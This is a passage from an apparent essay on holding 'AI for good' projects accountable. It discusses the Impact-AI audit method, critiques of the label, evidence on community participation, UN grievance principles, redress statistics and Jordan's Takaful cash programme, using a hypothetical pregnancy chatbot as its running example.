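An outside auditor is a substitute for the second stage, finding things out. Many audits of AI look for bias, security flaws or breaches of the law. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) present a method called Impact-AI, designed mainly for auditing projects that claim to serve the public or the planet. They complain that such claims are vague about what counts as "good", even when the claims invoke the SDGs, and that few people check the results. They developed the method at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, with Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, an NGO that assesses how companies serve the public interest.

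The audit begins only if the project's owners agree. The auditors then read what the project has published and ask for its funding details, technical documents and any earlier audits. They adapt their questions to the case and consult independent experts in the field, who for the chatbot might be an obstetrician and a local midwife.

The auditors then hold at least four interviews, with 218 questions on 68 topics. They interview someone who runs the project in the first two and a technical lead in the others. The first interview covers governance, including who makes the final decisions, why the team chose AI over simpler options and how affected people took part in that choice. The auditors also ask for the project's theory of change, a step-by-step account of how its work should lead to the promised result.

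Setting out a theory of change can quickly expose a weak claim. The chatbot's would be roughly that a woman describes a danger sign, the chatbot recognises it and tells her to go to hospital, she believes it, she finds transport, and the hospital has staff to treat her. The company may have excellent data on the first two steps and none on the rest.

The second interview covers the project's finances and its effects on people and the environment. The auditors ask whether people affected by the system can complain, whether anyone investigates complaints, what harm the project might do and how the team would respond. The two technical interviews cover the training data, how well the system performs for different groups, privacy protection and energy use.

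The auditors may also interview users or other affected people, but only "if necessary and relevant". That condition is the method's main weakness as a test of accountability. A project leader can sincerely describe a complaints line that no patient has heard of, and the easiest way to discover this is to ask patients.

Finally, the auditors analyse the transcripts and documents and rate the project against 32 criteria on a five-colour scale from green to red. One criterion is whether there is convincing evidence that the project achieved its intended outcomes. Another is whether outsiders have enough ways to criticise the project and take part in it. The auditors judge existing evidence and don't run their own trial, so a green rating for outcomes can be no more reliable than the studies behind it.

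The method has changed since the researchers described it. HIIG's *Impact AI* page now lists seven steps and 25 criteria, and invites projects to apply for an assessment in 2027. The first published report covers Full Fact AI, software that helps journalists and fact-checkers find claims worth checking. It describes the software's strengths and possible improvements, and makes recommendations. Züger told Döbereiner in the interview *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple* that the criteria draw on human rights and the SDGs, and that established NGOs ran the first two projects her team audited.

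The woman would learn much more from an audit like this than from an impact report. She could find out who has authority over the chatbot, whether anyone reads complaints, and whether the company ever considered using nurses instead. Outsiders would have chosen the questions, and a published rating would let her compare the company with other projects. But the projects that apply are probably more careful than those that don't, so good results for the first few would be weak evidence about AI for social good in general.

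The audit helps less with the last part of the test. The company answers questions voluntarily and gets feedback and recommendations in return. If the auditors gave its complaints procedure a red rating, the company could leave the procedure unchanged. It might get bad publicity, but it would still have no duty to answer. Züger and colleagues acknowledge this problem, quoting other researchers' remark that people often see audits as "an academic, intellectual exercise". They hope to use their findings to press for changes in individual projects and, once they have more cases, across the field.

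The foundation could make the audit's findings enforceable through its grant agreement, by requiring the company to respond to every red rating within 30 days and to fix the problem or lose its next payment. The auditors could ask the same questions and write the same report, but the company would have to act on it. If the agreement also let the local assembly call for an audit, the women could start the process themselves.

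### Are good results enough?

Many people who work in poor districts would object that pregnant women need skilled care, and that every month or dollar a project spends on assemblies and audits is one it doesn't spend on that care. The objection is serious. If the chatbot leads to 250 more births with skilled staff each year, and oversight takes a tenth of the budget, 25 of those women might give birth without skilled help each year. They matter as much as the woman with the headache, but they won't speak at any forum because they will never know what they missed.

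One problem with this argument is that an average can hide the people a system has harmed. The figure of 250 could mean that 250 women gained skilled care and nobody lost it. It could also mean that 350 gained it, while 100 others who would have gone to hospital didn't go because the chatbot wrongly reassured them. The company would truthfully report the same rise from 80% to 85% in both cases. If most of the 100 spoke a dialect that the chatbot often misread, a few complaints might lead the company to the fault. Fixing it could help up to 100 women a year, four times as many as would lose out because of the oversight. These numbers are invented, but the company can't know whether oversight is worthwhile until it knows what is going wrong.

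The people a system harms may not be its users. Rubenstein mentions programmes that give cash to poor people, which are popular partly because they let recipients decide what they need. Some evidence, which other researchers contest, suggests that neighbours who receive nothing end up with fewer assets, lower consumption and less life satisfaction. A charity that surveyed only recipients could report excellent results without hearing from these neighbours.

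Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was not AI, but the scandal over its errors shows why a claim of benefit doesn't make a system accountable. Horizon handled millions of transactions a day, and the Post Office insisted that it was reliable. When the software showed money missing from branches, the Post Office often blamed the people who ran them, and it prosecuted hundreds. Those who said the computer was wrong had to persuade the same organisation that was accusing them, and the number of transactions Horizon got right could not resolve their complaints. A group of them finally won in the High Court in 2019, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024.

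The objection still holds in some cases. When a river is about to flood, a developer should send the warnings first and answer questions afterwards. A free app that suggests reading exercises doesn't need a local assembly with power to suspend it, because a family that dislikes it can delete it. Oversight should grow with how much harm a system can do and how hard the system is to avoid. A small health chatbot might need only a telephone number, a nurse who can correct its advice and an outsider who can overrule the company.

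Accountability procedures can also fail to help anyone. A woman the chatbot wrongly reassured may never connect its answer with what happened to her, so the company needs to look for unreported harm. If the chatbot doesn't improve care, even a fully accountable company should close it and spend the money on midwives.

### Birhane's critique and the UN programme's defence

The argument from results assumes that "AI for good" has produced results, but Abeba Birhane doubts that its supporters have shown many. Birhane founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and once served on the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body. In *AI for Good*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, Birhane (2026) argues that hunger, violence against women and unequal schooling are political problems, and that solving them takes negotiation and changes to existing institutions, which no technology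 can supply.

She also objects to the tools and the companies behind them. Many AI systems learn from data that reflect existing inequality, so in her view even well-meaning developers build "a palace with rotting wood". She accuses Microsoft and Google of promoting good works while contributing to war, inequality and environmental damage, and says that the label helps companies deflect criticism. She would drop the term, support small community organisations that do useful work without advertising it as "good", and have governments demand sound evidence of benefits before adopting a system.

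Birhane's most persuasive point is her demand for evidence, because governments do buy systems based on promises. Her political argument works against anyone who says that AI will end hunger, but not against a company that says only that its chatbot will get more women in one district to a midwife. That claim could be true even if the district's politics stayed the same. Birhane also doesn't name the small organisations she admires or report their results, and they should have to meet her standard too. A local group may be easier to confront than a company abroad, but it can still ignore a complaint.

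*AI for Good*, ITU's impact report on the UN programme it runs, concedes that people can misuse AI and that it can increase inequality and strengthen monopolies. ITU argues that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people use it, so governments should steer it towards the SDGs, for example by funding uses that may not make money at first, such as health care in places with few services. This is a reasonable answer to Birhane's call to abandon the label, since companies would go on building AI without the label and might have even less reason to serve poor districts.

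ITU also recommends openness about data, clear rules and a "right of reply" for users. The right of reply comes closest to what the woman needs, but the recommendation doesn't specify who would have to respond to her or what would happen if the response was poor. ITU's *AI for Good Impact Report* (2026) says autonomous systems raise new questions about accountability and human oversight. ITU could begin to answer them by asking each developer in its project repository to state who must reply to a complaint, how soon, and which outsider can order a correction.

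## Judging evidence of community participation

A right of reply helps people only after a system has treated them badly, but participation can give them a say while a company is still deciding what to build. The maker of the pregnancy chatbot might say that it designed the service "with local women". That could mean that the women chose the project and could have cancelled it, or that twelve of them met for one afternoon to choose the chatbot's name. A reader can often tell which from the company's records.

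### From being informed to holding a veto

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, set out the best-known way to rank claims of participation. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies her eight-rung ladder to AI. The lowest two rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to educate or "cure" people without giving them any influence. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people may speak but others decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

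The chatbot company informs women when it puts up a poster about the service, and consults them when it runs a survey. It enters a partnership if a women's group must also approve any change to the advice on danger signs. The group has delegated power if it can veto a change alone, and control if it runs the service and hires the company to maintain it.

According to *The Right to AI*, AI users are rarely more than informed or consulted. *The urban right to AI* (2026) also counts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenism when they give people no enforceable influence.

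A higher rung is not always better. Many women would rather leave medical advice to midwives, and few have time to run a company. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) shorten the ladder to four modes (consult, include, collaborate and own) and say ownership need not be the goal of every project. The same people can also have different amounts of power over different decisions. The women might be able to veto the use of their messages but only comment on the wording of reminders, and one label for the whole project would hide that difference.

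### Five decisions and the records they leave

The table lists five decisions to check, with the record that would show that local women influenced each one.

| Decision | Record that would show influence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Minutes, dated before the grant application, of a meeting that could have chosen more nurses instead | Photographs of a launch event |
| What problem to solve | The plan before and after an objection, with the reason for the change | A survey about features the company had already chosen |
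| Whose data to use | A signed agreement on uses, payment and withdrawal | A box that users must tick |
| What counts as success | A measure the women proposed, with a budget line to pay for it | Quotations from satisfied users |
| When to stop | A written power to suspend the service, and an example of its use | A promise to listen |

The date of a meeting matters because a company can sincerely discuss whether to build something it has already promised to a funder. The earlier plan matters too, because if women asked for replies on Sundays and the company now provides them, their request seems to have influenced the design, unless the first draft already included Sunday replies.

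In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) proposes that any claim of participation come with a record of at least the project stage, the groups that took part, the decisions they influenced and how their input became a decision. Readers can use this record to examine the claim, but it does not guarantee that the participation was good.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a more ambitious "Participation Ledger", which would record how a project recruited people, what they consented to and what it paid them. It would also link their contributions to changes in the system and to tests that later versions must pass. If a midwife pointed out that local women describe blurred vision as "smoke in the eyes", the company would add the phrase to its tests, and anyone could check whether next year's chatbot still recognised it. Community representatives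 could also hold vouchers that let them pause a particular function. So far the ledger is a design based on the documents of four urban projects, and its effect on a working system is unknown.

Refusals are the hardest influence to document, because a project that never happened leaves few records. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations decide against building AI systems or abandon them. They reviewed published literature, a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, and sorted the reasons into six groups. One is feedback from affected people and other stakeholders, and others include cost, technical problems, legal concerns and changes of priority inside the organisation. A cancelled project is therefore poor evidence that a developer respects refusals, since the money may have run out. Better evidence would be a written objection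 followed by a dated decision that cites it, made while the developer could still have gone ahead.

### What reviews of participatory AI have found

Delgado and colleagues collected 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, for example how the system explained its results. Only eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose, and only eight gave them a say in the model, such as which information it would use.

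None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. The choice of papers partly explains this, because if a community had persuaded a team not to use AI, the project would be unlikely to appear in a paper about designing it. The choice of papers does less to explain the other counts. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects, and only three projects involved community members throughout. In 57, the team consulted people only once, about their preferences or values.

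Most of the researchers interviewed wanted to do more participatory work but faced deadlines, short grants and managers with other priorities. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that two hours was better than nothing. That defence is reasonable as long as researchers also state the two hours when they publish.

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn that developers could use participation as a cover, or "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation is work when people's clicks, labels or messages improve a system, often without pay or even their knowledge. Consultation is a short exercise on the developer's terms, while justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. The chatbot's users would be doing work whenever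 the company trained a new version on their messages. If the company counted all of them as participants, it could truthfully report 5,000 a year without having asked any of them for an opinion.

Sloane and colleagues base their warning on experience in other fields. For example, some cities require a public workshop before they issue a building permit, and experts may hold the workshop but ignore what people tell them. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens in AI. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent, letting them opt out and offering to pay them for their work.

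Abeba Birhane, the critic of "AI for good", and six researchers from Google and DeepMind trace the history further back in *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). They point out that British colonial rulers in Africa governed through local chiefs, which gave their orders an appearance of local consent. They also argue that participation organised by a company cannot replace democratic decisions. If the health ministry wanted to give the police access to women's messages, a workshop would be no substitute for a law and a public debate. The review compares three cases in detail, so it explains how participation can go wrong but not how often.

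Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects in *Voices in the Loop* gives a more hopeful picture. People took part in defining the problem in 85 projects and in governance in 72, but in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in nine. The difference from the eight in 80 that Delgado and colleagues found is mostly due to selection, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions and searched mainly in English and German. The atlas shows that communities can take part early, even when a developer calls it impractical, but it doesn't measure how many developers let them.

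### What community organisations said

Much of this evidence comes from the people who build the systems. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) instead interviewed people from organisations that work with those builders. The 16 interviews, held in late 2023, covered 14 AI projects in areas such as farming, health, refugees and the environment. Most of the interviewees worked for non-profits, international organisations or government bodies.

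Funders strongly influenced what these projects tried to do. One organisation sent several ideas to a technology company offering a grant, and the company passed over the one the organisation considered a priority. The grant paid for three months of help from a student team. The students published a paper on their model, which the organisation never used. Another interviewee described building a data platform with "all the things the funder wants to see in it", and warned that such a platform might suit nobody in the field.

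The organisations did substantial work on the projects. Staff gathered data by hand, obtained ethical approval and corrected the developers' misunderstandings of local conditions. One doubted a student team's report of accuracy above 90%, and suggested that the model had fitted its training data too closely to work on new cases. Another worked on a phone service that, much like the chatbot, gave mothers health information. Few people signed up at first, partly because scams had made them wary of giving out their numbers, so staff had to win their trust in person.

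Only two of the 14 projects reached deployment: a chatbot that answered farmers' questions and a platform that helped government agencies detect misinformation during elections. The election project used a simple linear regression because the organisation, which had helped choose the solution, did not want a tool that only highly trained analysts could run.

The technology teams usually judged success by the accuracy of their models, which helped them publish. The organisations cared more about whether anyone used the result. An interviewee who worked on an Indigenous language wanted to know how many people in the community were using the model, but the partnership produced academic papers instead. Accuracy matters because an inaccurate pregnancy chatbot would be dangerous, but a model can score well in a laboratory and still go unused.

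Many interviewees lowered their expectations as the projects went on and came to value what they had learned or the publicity they had gained. Some also needed well-known partners to win their next grant. A warm letter from a partner organisation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the partner may have good reasons to stay friendly with a developer whose system it never received.

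The title comes from an interviewee who wanted researchers to ask what an organisation needed before choosing a tool. The interviewees also wanted to co-lead projects with the technology teams and to have their staff trained to keep a system running after those teams left. Lin and colleagues endorse co-leadership and report that both deployed projects met all of these wishes.

The sample is too small to show that co-leadership caused the deployments. Interviewees had initiated seven of the 14 projects for their organisations, and both deployed projects were among those seven. But the other five were not deployed, and if the two deployments had been spread at random across the 14 projects, both would have fallen among those seven nearly one time in four. The case for co-leadership rests more on what the interviewees described, and on the fairness of sharing decisions with people who do so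 much of the work.

The true deployment rate could be higher or lower than two in 14. Some projects were still running and may have succeeded later. But Lin and colleagues found organisations through English-language websites and reports, which tend to feature well-funded projects with good news to report. Of the 50 organisations they wrote to, 14 replied.

### What the developers' side adds

Later research suggests that developers' working conditions explain some of these disappointments. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, interviewed 26 researchers, mostly at universities in rich countries. Universities reward them for publishing new methods, and months spent making software work for a charity may not lead to a paper. Students graduate, grants end and the charity's volunteers move on. Partner staff often do the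 extra work without pay. A developer can therefore let a community down even after listening to it, which is a reason to check whether a project has a maintenance budget as well as meeting minutes.

Majumdar and colleagues list more than half of their 38 projects as deployed, a far higher share than two in 14. This is unsurprising, because they recruited experienced researchers with successful collaborations. Researchers and their partners may also mean different things by "deployed". One researcher said that deployment "may be just enough to write a paper", which would not satisfy a partner hoping for a permanent service. Published research often doesn't mention whether a system was deployed. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (Abilov, Zhang and Lamba, 2025) reports that only one of the 12 papers accepted for a social-good theme at a 2021 language-technology conference mentioned deployment.

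One story from the interviews supports giving partners more power. A partner organisation asked for detailed control over a system's output, and the researchers built an elaborate interface to provide it. Once the staff trusted the results, they no longer needed most of the controls, but the researcher believed they would never have adopted the system without those controls.

### Who spoke for the community

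A senior official told one of the researchers interviewed by Majumdar and colleagues that using AI to protect wildlife was "an awesome idea". The rangers who patrolled the land disagreed and wanted better shoes and guns, because the poachers were better armed. A project could have obtained a signed letter of support from this organisation while most of the people doing the work opposed it.

Developers often treat a partner organisation as speaking for the people it serves. In *Becoming Good at AI for Good*, Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues (2021) describe how Microsoft's AI for Good team relies on partners to help define good outcomes. Their guide to planning a project has seven questions, on matters such as the partner's goals, computers, technical skills and data, but none about what the people affected by the system want or whether they agree to it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a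 similar gap in *Come to us first*, which reports the views of staff but not those of the farmers, refugees and mothers they serve.

Even a direct invitation reaches some people more easily than others. Birhane and colleagues note that participatory projects typically miss the worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't belong to the right networks. A researcher interviewed by Delgado and colleagues admitted starting with "the people we could easily contact" and leaving out those the project most wanted to benefit.

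The company would find it easiest to contact women who already use the chatbot. It might overlook women without phones, women whose husbands read their messages, speakers of a dialect that the chatbot misinterprets, and the nurses who deal with its false alarms. An evaluator can compare the attendance list with a list of everyone the system could harm. The evaluator can also check who chose the participants, which language the meeting used, whether the company paid for travel and childcare, and whether the minutes record any disagreement. If the company pays a spokesperson's salary, the evaluator should also look for someone else to ask.

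Delgado and colleagues found projects that replaced community members with experts who represented them, or with models trained to make the choices participants would make. They also mention researchers who use language models to generate answers users might give. These methods spare people from voting on every small decision, but a simulated patient can't object to being in a study or refuse to let a company use patients' messages.

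### A Māori broadcaster that kept its data

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster belonging to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of stronger community control. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading aloud. Birhane and colleagues report that in ten days the community recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech, enough to build tools such as speech recognition.

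Te Hiku refused to share the recordings with companies that could have used them to build their own products. Its supporters argued that sharing them would let businesses with no connection to the language shape the language's future. They insisted that any technology built from the recordings should be made by Māori people and primarily benefit them. Te Hiku wrote a licence, based on *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), that sets conditions on the use of its data and tools.

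The Te Hiku case has most of the records the chatbot company would need. The community chose the problem, supplied the data, set the terms and refused offers that did not meet them. Its refusal was effective because Te Hiku held the recordings itself and had the authority to act for its owners. The women in the chatbot's district have no such organization to act for them, and the company holds their messages on its servers.

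A second case in *Power to the People?* shows that wide participation does not always bring the same control. Masakhane, a network of over 400 people from more than 20 countries, works on machine translation for African languages. Members vote on meeting agendas and move freely between roles, and one project produced 46 translation benchmarks (standard tests). But the network shares much of its work openly, and Birhane and colleagues warn that a company with more computing power could take the data and keep most of the profit.

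Keeping data private has limits. In 2023, Te Hiku's staff complained that OpenAI had trained its Whisper speech system partly on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio from the internet. Te Hiku could refuse to share its own archive, but it could not control recordings that others had put online.

### Whether participation improves results

The two main reasons to involve people in a decision are that they may have a right to a say in what affects them and that their involvement may lead to better results. The right does not depend on the results. But if the chatbot company claims that its meetings with women will save lives, it needs evidence. Some of the best evidence comes from two trials, neither involving AI, in Ugandan health clinics.

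Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, studied 50 rural clinics in nine districts and randomly assigned half of them to a community monitoring programme. Local organisations gave villagers a report card on their clinic's performance. Villagers and health workers met separately, then together, to agree on a plan for improving the service, which the villagers were to monitor. A year later, deaths of children under five were about a third lower around the monitored clinics, at 97 per 1,000 live births compared with 144 around the others. Outpatient visits were 20% higher.

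Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson (2019) tested a programme of meetings and report cards, closely modelled on the earlier one, on a much larger scale in *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability*. Their trial covered 376 clinics in 16 districts and more than 14,000 households. Treatment quality and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but the programme had no detectable effect on child deaths or on how often people used the clinics. The researchers also found no evidence that monitoring by villagers had caused the better treatment.

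The later trial deserves more weight on child deaths because it included over seven times as many clinics. The first trial had only 25 clinics on each side, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have distorted the comparison, and small trials that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The first result may still have been real, because child mortality in Uganda had roughly halved between the two trials, leaving the later programme fewer deaths to prevent.

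Information may also matter. In 2017 Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson reported that the gains from the first programme had lasted, while a separate experiment that held meetings without report cards had achieved nothing. They argued that villagers who knew how their clinic performed could challenge its staff on problems the staff could fix. The chatbot company could cheaply provide similar information by showing women its error rates before asking for their views. But villagers in the larger trial also had report cards, so information was not enough to reduce deaths there.

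In both trials, villagers could question, persuade and embarrass health workers, but the programme gave them no power to dismiss staff or withhold their pay. On Arnstein's ladder, they were better informed than most people officials consult, but they had no veto. The trials therefore give the chatbot company little basis for promising that the meetings it held will reduce deaths, and they do not show what would happen if the women could suspend the service.

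## Judging evidence of redress

Participation comes too late to help the woman with the headache. She wants an explanation, help paying for her treatment and a change that protects the next woman. A lawsuit over misleading claims might correct the company's advertising, but it would give her none of these.

The existence of a company's complaints page proves little about redress, because such a page is easy to set up. An evaluator learns more by finding out what happened to the people who used it, and by looking for people who had reason to use it but didn't.

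### One complaint from start to finish

The woman's complaint has to get through eight steps and can fail at any of them. Most failures leave evidence that an evaluator can look for.

| Step | How it can fail | Trace of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| She learns that the chatbot was wrong | She puts her illness down to bad luck | Hospital cases that nobody reported to the company |
| She finds the channel | The address is on a website she has never opened | Surveys in which few users know they can complain |
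| She files | The form is in the wrong language, or the journey costs a day's pay | Unfinished forms, and few complaints from remote villages |
| She gets reasons | The company sends a standard sentence | Identical replies to different complaints |
| A person with authority reviews the case | The reviewer can only repeat the system's answer | Almost no reversals |
| She receives a remedy | The company admits the error and does nothing | Successful complaints with no payment or correction |
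| She can appeal | The appeal goes back to the same office | No outside body has ever changed a result |
| The company fixes the fault for others | It corrects only her case | The same complaint arrives month after month |

The early failures are the hardest to detect because people who give up before filing a complaint don't appear in the company's records. Ten complaints a year could mean that the chatbot rarely makes mistakes or that hardly anyone knows where to complain. To find out, the company could ask a sample of users whether they know about the complaints line, or compare hospital cases with the chatbot's messages.

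Human review is easier to claim than to do well. The reviewer needs the power to change the result, time to read the case and information that the system didn't have. A nurse who sees only the chatbot's answer and has 90 seconds per complaint will usually agree with it. Few reversals could reflect this kind of review, but they could also mean that the original answers were right, so an evaluator should ask an outside midwife to recheck some rejected complaints.

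### What the UN expects of companies

The best-known standard for such procedures is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed that June. Like the SDGs, the Principles are not legally binding. They give governments a duty to protect people from abuse by businesses, and businesses a responsibility to respect human rights. This responsibility applies to companies of every size, though a start-up can have simpler procedures than a multinational.

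To respect human rights, a company must avoid violating them and address any harm it is involved in. It may also do good works, but under the official commentary on Principle 11 these do "not offset a failure to respect human rights". The chatbot company can't use 250 better births to excuse one woman's illness, because the women who benefited have no right to forgive the harm on her behalf. The company owes her a remedy, even if it has good reason to keep the chatbot running.

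The same reasoning applies to the goals. Roel Nieuwenkamp, who chaired a working party on responsible business at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), wrote on the Dutch site Duurzaam Ondernemen that he had seen companies excuse forced labour in their supply chains by pointing to a scholarship programme for girls. He called this "a no go" and argued that a company cannot make up for harming one goal by doing well on another.

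The 2030 Agenda mentions the Principles, but *UN Guiding Principles at 10* (2021) found little evidence that governments used them for guidance when drawing up the goals. The Principles define a grievance broadly, as a perceived injustice that may rest on law, contract, custom or "explicit or implicit promises". The woman could complain that the company promised her district better care and gave her worse, even if it broke no law.

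Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or help to provide one. If the harm is only linked to its product through a business partner, the company doesn't have to provide the remedy itself, but it should use its influence over the partner. This is hard to apply to AI because of what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands": so many parties contribute to a system that it is difficult to tell who is responsible. *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021), from OHCHR B-Tech, a UN project that applies the Principles to technology companies, describes how people struggle to find the responsible company or the right place to complain. The chatbot company could solve this for the woman by accepting every complaint and settling with its suppliers later.

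Under Principle 29, companies should set up or join a complaints procedure that people can use directly, and it must not prevent them from going to court. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for the procedure. It should be *legitimate*, so that people trust it and neither side can interfere with how it is run. It should be *accessible*, so that people know about it and get help with barriers such as language, literacy, cost, distance and fear of reprisals. A *predictable* procedure has known stages, a rough time limit for each and a clear range of outcomes. An *equitable* one gives complainants fair access to information, advice and expertise, which for the woman might mean a copy of her messages and an hour with an independent midwife.

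The procedure should also be *transparent*, to the complainant about her case and to the public about overall performance. It should be *rights-compatible*, with outcomes that respect human rights, and a *source of continuous learning* from patterns in complaints. The last criterion applies only to procedures that companies help to run. These should rely on *engagement and dialogue*, because a company can't fairly be both the subject of a complaint and its only judge.

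A company could meet most of these criteria on paper without helping many people. A 2017 United Nations report noted that the Principles set criteria for procedures but do not explain what counts as an effective remedy. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, has found that few procedures run outside the state fulfil their intended role. Oxfam (2026) described many company systems as driven by compliance and poor at delivering remedies.

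UN guidance fills some of the gaps. OHCHR B-Tech's *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021) advises technology companies to accept complaints about every right their products might affect, so a company with a health chatbot would need more than a mailbox for privacy questions. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) covers organisations that buy AI, such as a health ministry. It recommends telling people before a system is used on them and when it affects their rights, and giving complaint bodies enough money and power to enforce their decisions.

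The Working Group would also shift the burden of proof from the person harmed to the business or public authority. The company can look up what its chatbot told the woman and why, but she can't inspect the chatbot herself. The Working Group accepts the promise of AI, and its report repeats the common view that digital technology is essential to achieving the SDGs. But the report gives little evidence on company procedures. It praises the consultancy Accenture for letting staff and others raise concerns about AI, without giving the number of complaints or their results.

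Newer UN work is mostly about preventing harm. The High Commissioner's report of June 2026 focuses on due diligence, the search for risks to people's rights, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. In July, B-Tech helped launch a project on due diligence in the design of AI products, as Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports. Better design could have prevented the woman's illness, but it can't compensate her for it.

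### Complaints to aid organisations and development banks

The Core Humanitarian Standard, a voluntary code for aid organisations that dates from 2014 and was last revised in 2024, includes a commitment that people in crises can safely report complaints and get them addressed. Safety is important because a family that depends on an organisation for food may fear losing the next delivery if it complains. Organisations can ask independent auditors to certify that they meet the standard, but they can also adopt it without an audit, so an evaluator should ask to see the audit.

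Development banks offer a more independent route. Two or more people in the area of a World Bank project can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel if they believe the Bank broke its own policies and that this harmed them or probably will. If the Bank's board agrees, the Panel investigates and reports back, and the Bank's managers propose a response for the board to decide on. Since 2020 the two sides have also been able to try mediation. The Compliance Advisor/Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the Bank's private-sector lending, can also mediate or investigate.

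These bodies can question powerful officials, but they can't order anyone to pay compensation. They examine the lender's conduct, so they are better suited to a village that objects to the design of a whole project than to a family that has lost one month's payment. They also only take complaints about projects that a development bank helped to finance.

### How a 60% success rate can mean that 3% get redress

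In an invented example, a government uses an AI system to decide who gets a cash benefit, and the system wrongly excludes 20,000 applicants. Only 1,000 of them complain, and 600 win. The government can truthfully announce that 60% of complaints succeed, but it has restored the benefit to only 3% of the people it wronged, because the 60% figure leaves out the 19,000 who never complained.

The success rate can fall when redress improves. If a radio campaign persuaded 10,000 of the 20,000 to complain and 4,000 won, the success rate would drop to 40%, while the share of the 20,000 who got their benefit back would rise to 20%.

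The government can't look up the figure of 20,000, because unnoticed mistakes aren't recorded, but it can estimate the number by rechecking a random sample of refusals. If it had refused 300,000 people and inspectors visited 1,500 of them, they would expect to find about 100 who should have qualified. Allowing for chance, the government could then estimate that it had wrongly excluded between 16,000 and 24,000 people. Even the low end of that range is far more than the 600 successful complaints.

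At least once a year, a developer or the agency using its system should publish:

- the number of people the system assessed or advised, with an estimate of how many it wronged and how the developer made that estimate
- the share of those people who know they can complain
- the number of complaints, broken down by language, sex and district
- how many complainants received specific reasons, and the typical and longest waits
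- how many cases a person with authority reviewed, and how many results that person changed
- how many people received a remedy, including any back payments
- the number of appeals to an outside body, and their results
- the faults that complaints revealed, and how many other people the developer helped without waiting for them to complain

The last figure can matter more than the number of individual complaints that succeed. If the 600 successful complaints revealed that one faulty database had excluded 8,000 people, the government could restore the benefit to all 8,000. A small project may need to combine some groups so that nobody can identify a complainant, but it can still publish the totals.

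### Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan's National Aid Fund, a government agency, launched the Takaful cash programme in 2019 with help from the World Bank. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), the agency first checks basic eligibility, such as citizenship and an income below the poverty line. The budget can't cover everyone who passes, so an algorithm ranks families by poverty using 57 indicators, including household size, cars and electricity use. The poorest receive 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. It is unclear whether the algorithm uses AI, but someone who wants to challenge a result faces the same problems as with an AI system.

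In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. Those who missed out received a message saying they were "not among the poorest". The agency declined to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and kept changing. A family could therefore be rejected without learning which fact had counted against it.

Many applicants did not know that they could object. In a 2020 survey by the agency and UNICEF, the UN children's fund, 75% did not know they could complain about registration and 67% had never heard of the helpline. The agency received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022, which may mean that awareness had improved, although the agency attributed the high number to stricter eligibility rules.

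Human Rights Watch carried out 70 interviews, 36 of them with people who had applied for Takaful. The applicants' accounts show how complaints failed but not how often, because Human Rights Watch did not choose the applicants at random. A man named Misha'al spent half a day trying to find out why his payments had stopped. One office sent him to another, 90 minutes from his home, where dozens of people were queuing ahead of him. He gave up, so his complaint would not appear in any count of appeals. A woman the report calls Fatima did appeal online, and the agency confirmed its decision without explaining it.

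The agency had few staff for so many cases. It assigned 107 employees to the whole programme, and even if all of them had worked only on appeals, each would have had more than 900. The UN's World Food Programme had helped to set up a call centre, where 13 operators took almost 30,000 calls a month, or over 100 each per working day.

The agency told Human Rights Watch that it had trained staff to respond to all complaints and that the response rate had reached 98%. This may be true, but a response rate doesn't measure redress. The government in the invented example could answer all 1,000 complaints and still restore the benefit to only 3% of the people it wronged. Human Rights Watch's report gives no figure for how many of Takaful's 100,000 appeals succeeded.

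A high success rate for appeals might not be possible, because an appeal can correct wrong data but can't change a rule or increase a small budget. One man lost out after government records still listed him as the owner of a car he had given away 15 days earlier. The agency can fix such mistakes, and when a home visit reveals one, the algorithm ranks the family again. But the algorithm counts only Jordanian household members, and Jordanian women generally can't pass their citizenship to their children. A Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children therefore counts as living alone. An employee who rejected her appeal was applying the rule correctly, so only a change in the rule would help her.

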